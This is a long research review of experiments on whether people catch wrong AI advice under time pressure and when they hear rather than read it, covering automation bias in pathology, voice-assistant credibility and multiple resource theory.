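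In another condition, people had plenty of time but lost $0.80 for each mistake. They took 40% longer over their first answers, yet those who saw ChatGPT's explanations were again less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it (corrected p = 0.016). So stress, such as the fear of losing money, may make errors harder to catch even when people slow down. However, people usually identify only about 55% of these reviews correctly, which is close to guessing. People with expertise in a task might keep their correct answers more often.

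### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

One experiment tested this with 28 participants, 25 of whom were pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

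In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that experts switched from a correct estimate to an incorrect one that matched the AI's error equally often with and without a countdown. This happened after they saw the AI's advice in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells needed for a certain DNA test.

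These rates, both about 7%, don't measure how often people followed wrong advice, because the 280 assessments include many in which the AI was right. The data also can't show how many of the changes the AI caused, because nobody repeated the task without it, and experts who assess the same image two weeks apart may give different answers even without AI advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the experts did move further towards the AI's estimates when they had less time. Their average score on a version of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

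So time pressure increased the AI's influence without producing more wrong reversals. This is possible because an estimate can move several points towards the AI's without crossing the 25% line. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate change.

The reversals may have been more serious under time pressure. On average, the experts' estimates in these cases were 19.4 percentage points from the truth without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. But the errors varied widely within each group of 19, so this difference could be due to chance. Across all images, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it, whether or not they had a countdown.

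Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same data to study cases where an expert and the AI make similar mistakes. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own mistaken one, and they were also more confident. An expert's first judgment is little help in catching such errors, because it doesn't conflict with the advice.

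The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency but concluded that it did the opposite. They based this on how far the experts' estimates were from the AI's before and after the advice. For every extra point of initial distance, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. However, the same drop would occur if the experts had moved 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate without the countdown and 44% with it, however far apart the estimates started. The result may therefore be another sign that they relied more on the AI in general under time pressure.

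### Operators with seconds to decide

Studies of people who supervise machines are also mixed. In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions and could accept or reject an automated recommendation. They detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

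Another experiment, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Salatino and colleagues report that time pressure harmed performance with or without an automated aid, and that people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. But Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Both accounts can be true, because people might follow a lot of wrong advice overall but less of it when rushed.

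Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. In some scenarios an attack was clearly justified, in some it was clearly wrong, and in others it would kill enemies but also put civilians or infrastructure at risk.

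Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was justified, 2% of those where it was wrong and 60% of the difficult ones. The type of scenario was the only significant influence the researchers reported on these decisions. They did not report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed its wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure affected how well participants caught the AI's errors.

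People in the experiment did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions with the AI than without it. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. The average was also slightly lower with 4 seconds to decide (71) than with 15 (73). People who feel less responsible for a decision may put less effort into checking the advice, but the experiment did not test this.

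## Do people notice fewer errors in what they hear than in what they read?

People probably notice fewer errors of some kinds in what they hear than in what they read. In one series of experiments, people who listened to questions and puzzles fell for more of the traps in them than people who read them. But people generally understand speech about as well as text, and in the study closest to AI advice, listeners did worse only when the message was long. Participants had no deadline in any of these experiments on catching errors.

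### Questions with a false premise

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Moses and Noah are both biblical figures, so the question sounds right unless people compare the name with what they know. The question is a useful test of error-catching because people already know enough to spot the mistake.

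Geipel and Keysar (2022) gave 89 people 15 spoken and 15 written trivia questions in the first of five experiments in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*. Five questions in each set had a false premise. Participants knew that some questions might have one and could press a button marked "Wrong". They caught 53% of the false premises when reading and 43% when listening, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32).

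People did about equally well on ordinary questions in both formats, answering 81% correctly when reading and 80% when listening, and wrongly rejecting only 3% and 4%. These rates give a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.96 for reading and 1.57 for listening, while the criterion hardly changes, from 0.90 to 0.96. So listeners seem to have been worse at telling false premises from sound ones, rather than more reluctant to object.

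However, the effect depended on whether people listened or read first. Those who listened first caught significantly more false premises when they then read, but those who read first did about equally well in both. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading puts people in an analytical frame of mind, and that this carried over to the spoken questions.

Practice could produce the same pattern. Suppose that reading adds 10 percentage points to the detection rate, and that practice adds 10 points to whichever set comes second. People who listen first then gain 20 points when they switch to reading, while people who read first do equally well on both sets. If practice explains the pattern, both groups should do equally well overall, but if the benefit of reading carries over to listening, those who read first should do better. The groups did not differ significantly overall, though 89 participants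 could have been too few to detect a difference.

### Riddles and syllogisms

The other four experiments avoided this problem by giving each person only one modality.

| Participants | Task | Result when reading | Result when listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 English speakers in Chicago | Five riddles | 35% correct | 25% correct |
| 389 Mandarin speakers in Beijing | Four riddles and four plain problems | Riddles 15 points below plain problems | Riddles 26 points below plain problems |
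| 386 English speakers online | Five riddles | 54% correct, or 47% with the text in pieces | 37% correct |
| 149 English speakers online | Twelve syllogisms | 60% correct, with the text in pieces | 54% correct |

(These samples and the first add up to 1,366 people. The paper's total of 1,243 seems to leave out the 123 people who read riddles in pieces.)

Each riddle had a tempting wrong answer. One asked what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. To solve it, people have to catch a mistake in their own first thought rather than in something they were told. The riddles are still relevant to AI advice because, as Shaw and Nave found with chatbot users, an error is especially hard to catch when it matches the listener's first thought.

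In both experiments with English riddles, listeners did as well as readers on plain problems with no trap, so they evidently understood what they heard. The Beijing result is slightly less clear because some listeners occasionally couldn't hear the recording. When Geipel and Keysar excluded everyone with missing answers, readers scored 16 points lower on the riddles than on the plain problems, and listeners scored 25 points lower.

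The syllogisms tested whether people could judge an argument's logic without being swayed by its conclusion. For example, all living things need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are living things. People tend to accept the argument because its conclusion is true. In all twelve syllogisms, the logically correct answer conflicted with common knowledge. This experiment provided the weakest evidence of the five. Listeners scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference between the two groups was significant on one statistical test (p = 0.041) but narrowly missed significance on another (p = 0.051).

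### Is it because listeners can't go back?

In all five experiments, people could not review the problem once they clicked to give their answer. Before clicking, people who had the whole text could reread it as often as they liked, but listeners could not replay the recording.

Geipel and Keysar tested whether being able to reread mattered by showing one group the riddles a phrase at a time, with no way to return to an earlier phrase. This group solved 47% of the riddles, compared with 54% for people who saw the whole text and 37% for listeners. So rereading explains perhaps a little under half of the gap between ordinary reading and listening, and about 10 points remain.

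Geipel and Keysar take the remaining 10-point difference as evidence that speech itself changes how people think. But the difference could reflect readers' control over pace. Each phrase stayed on the screen until the reader clicked, so readers could dwell on it or reread it, while the recording played at a set speed. The same was true of the syllogisms. Text that disappears on its own would match speech more closely.

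*To Write or Not to Write* (Brown, 2021), a master's thesis that Keysar supervised, did match the timing by showing each written word for exactly as long as the spoken version lasted. Its 192 participants received three words and had to find a fourth that connects them, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water". Readers and listeners both solved 41% of the puzzles, and listeners remembered slightly more of the last three words (2.83 compared with 2.57). The puzzles did not set a plausible error against a correct answer, and intuition may even help people solve them, so this isn't a failed replication. But it does show that listening doesn't always impair thinking when the timing is the same.

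Afterwards, everyone in Brown's study answered three written reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. Listeners got 70% right and readers got 81% (p = 0.02). Listening might have left people thinking more intuitively. However, the listeners were also older, and the difference was significant only among people over 25. Geipel and Keysar gave participants similar questions after the syllogisms and found no significant difference (63% after listening, 68% after reading). It is therefore unclear whether listening or reading affects how people think about later questions.

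No independent group is known to have repeated Geipel and Keysar's experiments. The experiments used human voices, presented questions and puzzles rather than advice, and set no deadline. Someone getting AI advice through an earpiece instead hears a synthetic voice make a claim, often while another person is waiting for an answer.

### AI answers that people hear or read

González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA*, came closer to testing AI advice. An AI answered factual questions that people had asked Google, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of its answers were wrong. Online workers either heard the answers in a synthetic voice or read them, then accepted or rejected each one. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Each combination of modality and explanation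 type had 75 workers.

The AI gave its confidence in each answer and quoted evidence from Wikipedia. When the evidence was a single sentence, listeners judged 75.6% of the answers correctly and readers 74.7%. When it was a paragraph, listeners judged 70.4% correctly and readers 77.6%, a significant difference (p < 0.01). The longer evidence made listeners less accurate and seems to have helped readers slightly if at all.

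Listeners and readers overrelied on the AI at similar rates when its messages were short. With one sentence of evidence, listeners accepted 34% of the wrong answers and readers 32%. With a paragraph of evidence, readers accepted 30%. Listeners given a paragraph did not do significantly better than people who heard only the answer and the AI's confidence, a group that accepted 40%.

Listeners had trouble with dense information as well as length. González and colleagues wrote summaries that took as long to hear as the single sentence, about 15 seconds, but included more information. People who heard these summaries judged 71.3% of the answers correctly, significantly fewer than those who heard the single sentence.

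Many of the wrong answers that people accepted came with true but irrelevant evidence. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, for example, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his life that didn't mention adoption. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), each group made most of its errors on around 50 questions, and about 40 of these were the same across groups. Whether an error seemed plausible may therefore have mattered more than whether people heard or read it.

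The result for single sentences seems to conflict with the Moses experiment, where listeners missed more errors in one-sentence questions. One possible reason is that people in the Moses experiment already knew about Noah and only had to recall him, whereas González's workers often didn't know the answer and had to judge whether the evidence supported the AI's. The workers also had reason to be suspicious, since the AI stated its confidence and they lost money for accepting its mistakes. A paramedic who has just asked about a patient's medication is more like the people who knew about Noah. If she hasn't asked, she is more like González's workers, except that she has no quoted evidence to judge.

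Listeners can also miss errors in the words themselves. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, asked 48 people to read short sentences aloud. Software transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the transcription back once. In one example, "I do recommend your book" came back as "I really do command your book group". People located only 49% of the errors, although they knew what the sentence should have been. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of replaced words, but only 2% of added words. Yet 94% said errors were easy to identify when the voice spoke at normal speed. Nobody checked a written version, so we can't tell whether readers would have done better.

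*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) also compared spoken and written AI explanations. It found that 375 people judged the credibility of online claims more accurately with text or audio explanations than with graphics. But the researchers had built the explanations from the correct verdicts, so the experiment included no wrong advice and can't show whether people catch errors.

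### People understand speech about as well as text

Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no reliable difference in comprehension between listening and reading. The average advantage for reading was 0.07 standard deviations (p = 0.23). This result might seem to contradict the idea that listeners miss more errors.

The results behind that average varied with pacing and question type. Reading had a small advantage when people could read at their own pace (0.13, p = 0.049). When the experimenter set the pace, the results favoured listening, but not significantly. Reading had a larger advantage on questions that required inferences (0.36, p = 0.02) and none on questions about what the text literally stated. Catching an error takes more than literal understanding, because people have to compare the message with something else they know. So listeners could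 understand a message as well as readers do and still be less likely to notice that it is wrong.

People also pay less attention outside the laboratory. Del Tufo's *What neuroscience says about reading versus listening* describes a study in which students either read or listened to a podcast in their own time. The listeners did worse on a quiz, and many said they had been doing other things while listening.

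### Four possible explanations, and what they predict under a deadline

Geipel and Keysar argue that speech encourages intuitive thinking. Children learn to speak without effort and people mostly use speech informally, whereas reading takes years of instruction and people often do it for school or work. If this is right, listeners should miss plausible errors more often than readers do, even in short messages and with plenty of time. A deadline might then narrow the gap between listeners and readers, because readers would also have to rely on their first thought. González's result for single sentences counts against a strong version of this explanation.

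Listeners also have no control over pace, so they can't slow down at a drug name as readers can. This should matter more under a deadline, especially with long messages. Slowing all the speech down is a poor substitute for control. When Nowrin and Vertanen slowed the voice by 30%, people were no better overall at telling whether a sentence contained an error, and they were significantly worse when it contained unusual words.

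A third possibility is that listening puts more load on working memory, because people have to hold the words in mind while checking them. A deadline or a second conversation should make this worse. González's result for dense summaries fits this explanation. Brown also cites research in which people's pupils widened more when they heard problems than when they saw them, which is a sign of mental effort.

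But other evidence suggests that listening is no harder than reading. Geipel and Keysar point out that people often remember lists of digits better after hearing them, and in their own study, listeners did as well as readers on problems without a trap. *Using the Visual World Paradigm to Study Retrieval Interference* cites experiments in which people who controlled the pace took less time to listen to sentences than to read them. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, people's minds wandered slightly more when they listened than when they read, but the difference was not significant.

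Making a message harder to take in can help people catch errors. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people caught more false premises when the questions were in a hard-to-read font, though they also answered fewer valid questions correctly. If listening were just a harder way of reading, it might also have helped people catch errors.

Finally, listeners can't go back over what they've heard. In the experiment that presented riddles in pieces, this seemed to lower performance by about 8 points. It should matter less under a tight deadline, because readers wouldn't have time to reread either.

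A deadline could therefore widen or narrow the gap between listeners and readers, depending on which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to test both groups with and without time pressure, using messages of different lengths.

### How much time is left for checking?

Speech also takes up time that people could spend checking. The time left for checking is the time limit minus the time it takes to hear or read the advice, which is the number of words divided by the speaking or reading speed. Nowrin and Vertanen used 200 words a minute as the normal speed for a synthetic voice, which is close to the default in commercial systems, and 140 as a slow speed. The table adds a middle speed of 150 and a reading speed of 240. These last two figures are illustrative, and real reading speeds vary with the person and the text.

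| How a 30-word recommendation arrives | Time to take it in | Time left of 30 seconds | Time left of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at 140 words a minute | 12.9 s | 17.1 s | None |
| Speech at 150 words a minute | 12 s | 18 s | None |
| Speech at 200 words a minute | 9 s | 21 s | 1 s |
| Reading at 240 words a minute | 7.5 s | 22.5 s | 2.5 s |

With 30 seconds to decide, a reader has 1.5 to 5.4 seconds more than a listener, and both have time to check something. With the 10 seconds that Rosbach's pathologists had, the slower voices would still be talking when time ran out. González's spoken paragraphs lasted 30 to 40 seconds, so under a 30-second limit most listeners would not have heard all the evidence.

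The difference almost disappears for very short messages. A three-word whisper like those from the *LlamaPIE* prototype takes about a second at any of these speeds. The wearer has plenty of time to check the advice, but the whisper doesn't include any evidence for it.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because people can start thinking about a message before it ends. A paramedic who hears a wrong drug name in the third word can start to doubt the advice while the voice continues. People may also not use all the time they have. Nowrin and Vertanen's participants took about two seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether a sentence contained an error.

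## Are people more likely to believe and follow advice they hear?

In shopping experiments, people followed spoken recommendations somewhat more often than written ones. In other experiments, people found wrong answers slightly more believable when they heard them than when they read them. But the shopping choices had no wrong answers, and the experiments on belief didn't ask people to act on what they heard. So it is plausible, but not established, that people act on wrong advice more often when they hear it. The workers in González's study, who had to accept or reject an AI's answers, accepted wrong ones at about the same rate in speech and in text when the messages were short.

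### Following a spoken recommendation

The main evidence on whether people follow advice more when they hear it comes from *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023) by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, which reports five online experiments with 6,103 people. Participants heard or read a recommendation for one of several products, such as beers or blenders, and then chose between them. They were more likely to follow recommendations they heard than ones they read. This was true for both human and automated voices, and for both hypothetical choices and choices with real consequences.

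An earlier poster by the three researchers, *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, includes results from three early experiments on following recommendations. The odds ratios below assume that the poster's coefficients are differences in log odds between hearing and reading. The last column shows how often listeners would follow a recommendation if readers followed it half the time.

| Participants | Choice | Odds ratio, hearing against reading | Listeners following, if readers follow 50% |
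|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | One of three products | 1.9 | 65% |
| 724 | One of three products (speech against handwriting) | 3.0 | 75% |
| 778 | One of two word games, which they then played | 1.5 | 59% |

These estimates vary a lot, and the larger ones may be too high. Reese (2023) interviewed the researchers for *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* and describes the effect as small but consistent.

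The experiments measured how readily people accept a recommendation, not whether they can tell a good one from a bad one, because no beer or word game was the wrong choice. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, and hearing the advice raises the share people follow from 50% to 59% regardless of quality. People would then follow about eight more correct suggestions and one more wrong one.

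### A sense of urgency

Mariadassou and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the transience of speech, which they argue gives people an urge to settle the matter. To test this, they showed some people a written recommendation in which each word disappeared shortly after it appeared. According to Reese, these people were as likely to follow the recommendation as people who heard it.

This is good evidence that the effect can occur without a voice. The evidence that urgency causes it is weaker, because when words vanish, readers also can't control their pace or reread.

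A human-like voice doesn't seem to explain the effect either. In one of the experiments on Mariadassou and colleagues' poster, people thought the spoken recommendations came from a less human source than the handwritten ones, but followed the spoken ones more often.

The messages in the experiments were short and simple, and people chose soon after receiving them. Levav told Reese that the influence of a recommendation would probably fade with time. An in-ear assistant also speaks briefly and just before a decision, so the experiments are closer to its use in these respects than most research on advice is. However, a paramedic with a doctor waiting on the radio already feels urgency, so a vanishing message may not add much more.

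### Comparing options by ear

Spoken recommendations may also have more influence because listeners find it harder to judge the alternatives. Munz and Morwitz (2020), in *Not-so Easy Listening*, ran fifteen experiments on shopping by voice. Listeners had more trouble than readers telling the options apart. They chose the recommended item more often, but also put off choosing more often.

Being able to put off a decision gives people some protection against bad advice, since they don't have to accept a suggestion they can't judge. But the less time people have, the harder it is to put off the decision, and the more likely they may be to take the suggestion.

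Munz's experiments in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* show that listeners have more trouble with information that needs a comparison, such as the number of entries in a dictionary, than with information that makes sense on its own, such as the label "recommended". In one experiment, people read or heard how a multivitamin's ingredients compared with recommended benchmarks. Readers readily noticed when the vitamin was better or worse than the benchmarks, while listeners rated it closer to the middle in both cases.

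In another experiment, people tried to reorder snack bars that were out of stock, and the shop offered a substitute with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. Listeners accepted it more often when the offer stated the comparison directly, for example by specifying how many more grams of protein the substitute had.

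So hearing an offer doesn't always make people more likely to accept it. These listeners responded less to the difference between good and bad options, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity (d′) rather than a greater readiness to accept. This loss could lead to both overreliance and underreliance. Like the paramedic, the listeners had to compare what they heard with something they remembered.

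People may lean on simple cues when information is hard to take in. Mohsenin and Munz (2025) report evidence for this in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*. Their evidence conflicts with the finding that a hard-to-read font helps people catch false premises, and the effect of difficulty on careful thinking remains in dispute.

### Losing the numbers

In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) found that listeners lose some kinds of information more than others. They compared voice assistants with webpages that offered the same basic and premium options. In one experiment, 218 students imagined buying an iPad and chose between slow delivery for $2.75 and fast delivery for $11.75. Of those who used a voice assistant, 51.9% chose fast delivery, compared with 23.2% on a webpage and 23.8% with a text chatbot that followed the same script as the voice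 assistant. The chatbot result rules out the back-and-forth of conversation as the cause.

In another experiment, 234 people heard or read about standard and luxury chocolates, chose between them, and then answered questions about the prices and flavours. Listeners got an average of 1.4 price questions right and readers 2.5, but both groups averaged 1.5 on the flavour questions. Listeners also chose the luxury box more often (51.5% compared with 35.0%). Park and colleagues conclude that listening makes it harder to process information that requires calculation, but that people take in attractive features just as well.

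The voice assistant was making an offer rather than giving advice, and buying better chocolates isn't an error. But a drug dose, like a price, is a number people have to compare with something else. If the result carries over, a paramedic might notice that the assistant has named the wrong drug but miss a wrong dose.

The effect shrank when the speaker was a person. In an experiment with 115 people buying earphones, 62.9% of those using a voice assistant paid for faster delivery, compared with 39.5% of those who spoke to a human agent reading the same script. Another experiment with 191 people had a similar result (45.3% and 19.6%). Human speech is as transient as synthetic speech, so transience alone can't explain the difference. Park and colleagues suggest that people find voice assistants rigid and stressful to talk to, which leaves them less capacity to think about prices. If so, the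 effect may weaken as assistants become easier to talk to.

Park's finding seems to contradict that of Mariadassou and colleagues, who found that people followed both human and automated voices more than text. The difference may be that Park's participants spoke to a live person on a call. The studies also measured different outcomes. Mariadassou and colleagues measured whether people followed a recommendation, while Park measured whether they paid for an upgrade.

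### Accepting the first suggestion

Voice assistants often present one option at a time, which makes the first option the default. In *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants*, Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2025) had 484 people buy batteries through Amazon's Alexa. Alexa offered one pack and, if the person declined, offered another. The researchers randomly varied the brand and price of the first pack.

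Half the participants accepted the first offer. People who heard fewer offers were more satisfied with their decision and more willing to let the assistant shop for them in future. But people who liked the first offer had no reason to continue, so hearing fewer offers may not have made them more satisfied. Everyone used the voice assistant, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted the first offer less often on a screen.

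An in-ear assistant that makes a single suggestion creates a similar default. But mistakes about batteries have minor consequences, and people might search longer if more were at stake.

### Believing what a voice says

People can follow spoken advice more often than written advice without believing it more. In another experiment from Mariadassou and colleagues' poster, 592 people heard or read headlines about bad events in various places. Listeners found the places less appealing as travel destinations than readers did (p = 0.029), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they believed the headlines.

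Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, found a difference in belief between people who heard answers and people who read them. They ran two experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 people, using answers to everyday questions such as what to do if you meet a wolf. Some people heard the answers in Alexa's voice, and the rest read the same words laid out as a search result. Half of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. After each answer, people rated how authentic, believable and accurate it was on a scale from 1 to 7.

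| Average credibility rating | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Inaccurate answers, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Accurate answers, second experiment | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Inaccurate answers, second experiment | 5.24 | 5.56 |

People found inaccurate answers more credible when they heard them than when they read them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each experiment (d = 0.24 and 0.23). Hearing accurate answers made them little or no more credible. The gap in credibility between accurate and inaccurate answers was about 0.5 standard deviations for readers and 0.3 for listeners. These gaps are rough calculations from the published averages and work much like d′. They suggest that listeners were less sensitive to errors, rather than just more trusting overall.

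The effect is modest. *Hearing or Reading* calls inaccurate information "far more credible" when a voice assistant reads it out, but the difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Readers also rated the credibility of the false answers well above the midpoint of 4, which suggests that written answers misled them too. Each person rated only three inaccurate answers, and the second experiment reused the same material, so the result may depend on those particular errors.

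Utz gives an example of how transience could matter. One answer listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis, followed by the claim that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. A reader can go back and see that the sentences conflict, but a listener has to remember the first while hearing the second. A two-word whisper is too short to contain that kind of contradiction.

Gaiser and Utz also varied whether the answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. In both experiments, listeners found answers with no source as credible as those from a reputable source. Readers rated unsourced answers less credible in the first experiment (5.37 compared with 5.65) but not in the second, where the difference between listening and reading was no longer significant. There is seldom time to name a source in a short spoken message, and these results suggest that listeners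 may find the message just as credible without one. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary of Gaiser's doctoral thesis from the German research institute where she worked, also reports that smart-speaker users rarely question the answers they receive.

### Adding a voice to text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues tested the effect of adding a voice to written answers. They had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated language model 20 set questions on subjects such as medicines, careers and cooking. Everyone saw the answers on screen, and half also heard a synthetic voice read them out.

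People who heard the voice rated the answers as slightly more accurate. The voice raised the odds of a higher rating by about 22%, and the effect was about half as large for answers about medicines. The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they intended to check the answers elsewhere.

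Cohn and colleagues didn't vary whether the answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether a voice makes people believe errors in particular. But the text stayed available, so the results do suggest that transience isn't the only reason people find speech credible. People who heard the voice also rated the system as more human-like, and that impression may have made its answers more convincing.

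The voice's accent may matter too. In one study, 199 American students heard search answers in synthetic voices and rated their accuracy on a 100-point scale. They rated accurate answers 12 points higher than inaccurate ones when the accent was American, but only 8 points higher when it was British. The students may have associated a British accent with authority. The study did not compare spoken answers with text.

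People also judged new technologies to be less risky when they heard a description than when they read one, but the effect didn't extend to familiar technologies. A paramedic might therefore be more at ease with an unfamiliar treatment if she hears about it instead of reading about it, but that wouldn't necessarily make her worse at spotting a false statement about the treatment.

### When text is more persuasive

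Text has an advantage over speech when persuasion depends on how much information people receive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations because they supplied a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

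Speech also limits how much an assistant can say, since a 300-word argument takes a minute and a half at 200 words a minute. An in-ear assistant that whispers a few words can't overwhelm the listener with facts. So hearing advice rather than reading it might make a short recommendation more persuasive but a long argument less so.

There is little direct evidence on how persuasive AI is when it speaks. A 2026 persuasion experiment included an audio group of only 24 people, but they could also see a transcript, and there was no clean comparison with text.

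### Is it the vanishing or the listening?

Mariadassou and colleagues' explanation is that people act on spoken advice because it disappears. Geipel and Keysar's is that listening itself encourages people to go with their intuition. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Comparison | If transience is responsible | If listening is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and text that vanishes at the same pace | No difference | People follow speech more |
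| Speech played once and speech they can replay | People follow speech played once more | No difference |
| Lasting text with and without a voice | No difference | People follow text with a voice more |

Mariadassou's experiment with vanishing text supports the explanation that transience matters. Geipel and Keysar's experiment with riddles shown in pieces is evidence against it, but its readers controlled the pace. Cohn's result fits the idea that listening matters, although the voice may have had its effect by making the system seem human rather than by encouraging intuition. None of these experiments compared speech played once with speech that people could replay.

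Both explanations could be right, because the experiments measured different things. People might rush their choices because spoken words disappear, as in the experiments with beers and blenders. The voice itself might also make a statement seem more credible.

A deadline could help separate these explanations. If people follow spoken advice because it makes them feel hurried, a real deadline should hurry readers too, narrowing the gap between listeners and readers. Park and colleagues found something like this with 256 people. When they limited people's capacity for analytical thinking, the difference between the voice assistant and the webpage disappeared. But a deadline could also narrow the gap if listening encourages intuition, so researchers would have to combine the deadline with the comparisons in the table.

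With longer messages, a deadline might widen the gap instead. In *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023), online workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search. For documents of more than 120 words, they took almost twice as long when they listened as when they read. The researchers still considered the spoken method reliable, but under a deadline the workers wouldn't have had the extra time. Workers who were better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli were significantly more accurate when listening, and that ability would matter even more to a paramedic in a noisy room.

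An experiment on AI advice would also need to include both right and wrong suggestions, to show whether speech makes people more likely to accept advice in general or worse at telling wrong advice from right. Gaiser and Utz's credibility ratings suggest the latter.

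## When is a spoken channel better for a busy person than a screen?

Speech is probably better than a screen when a person is looking at the evidence, the message is short and nobody else is talking. In most of the experiments comparing speech with text, participants had nothing else to look at, but a driver or surgeon who glances at a screen looks away from something that might show the advice is wrong. However, studies of busy people mostly measure how well they handle two tasks at once, and rarely test whether they catch wrong advice.

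### Why listening can leave more attention for checking

The main argument for voice comes from multiple resource theory, which Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), summarises after three decades of research. According to the theory, people have several limited pools of attention, and two tasks interfere less when they draw on different pools. Wickens separates the pools along four dimensions:

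- Stage: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Code: spatial tasks use different resources from verbal ones.
- Sense: hearing uses different resources from sight.
- Visual channel: focal vision, which people use to read and recognise objects, differs from ambient vision, which tracks movement and orientation.

A paramedic watching whether a patient can lift his arm is using focal vision on a spatial task. Whispered advice uses hearing and language, so she can take it in while she watches. Reading a message on a monitor also requires focal vision, so she has to look away from the arm.

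Wickens also describes a simple way to score how much two tasks interfere with each other. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets one more point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource, for a total between 0 and 8. The table shows the paramedic's scores, with every task counted as easy.

| Two tasks at once | Difficulty | Shared resources | Total |
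|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the arm and hearing advice | 2 | 1 (stage) | 3 |
| Watching the arm and reading advice | 2 | 3 (stage, sense, visual channel) | 5 |
| Listening to the doctor and hearing advice | 2 | 3 (stage, code, sense) | 5 |
| Listening to the doctor and reading advice | 2 | 2 (stage, code) | 4 |

So an earpiece should be better while she watches the patient, and a screen slightly better while she listens to the doctor. The scores are only illustrative, and the model can predict which combination will be worse but not whether either is safe.

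In a driving simulator, a version of this model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much a second task impaired drivers' responses to unexpected hazards. That figure is based on only nine combinations of road and display, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers prioritized it over other tasks.

### Sound seizes attention

*Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet and colleagues, 2011) combined 29 studies in which a second task interrupted people who were controlling a simulated vehicle. People did better on the interrupting task when they heard it than when they saw it, but hearing it generally didn't help them control the vehicle. The paramedic's ongoing task is caring for the patient, and the advice interrupts it. Speech should therefore help her take in the advice, but it may not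 help her watch the patient, and she needs to do both to notice an error.

Sound tends to seize attention at the expense of whatever a person is already doing, an effect called preemption. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt measured it in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (2005) with 36 students who used a joystick to control a drifting cursor. About every ten seconds, the students heard or read a phone number of 4, 7 or 10 digits and had to say it aloud. They responded after 0.62 seconds when they heard the number and 0.90 seconds when it appeared right beside the cursor. But hearing it made their tracking error 10% larger while they spoke.

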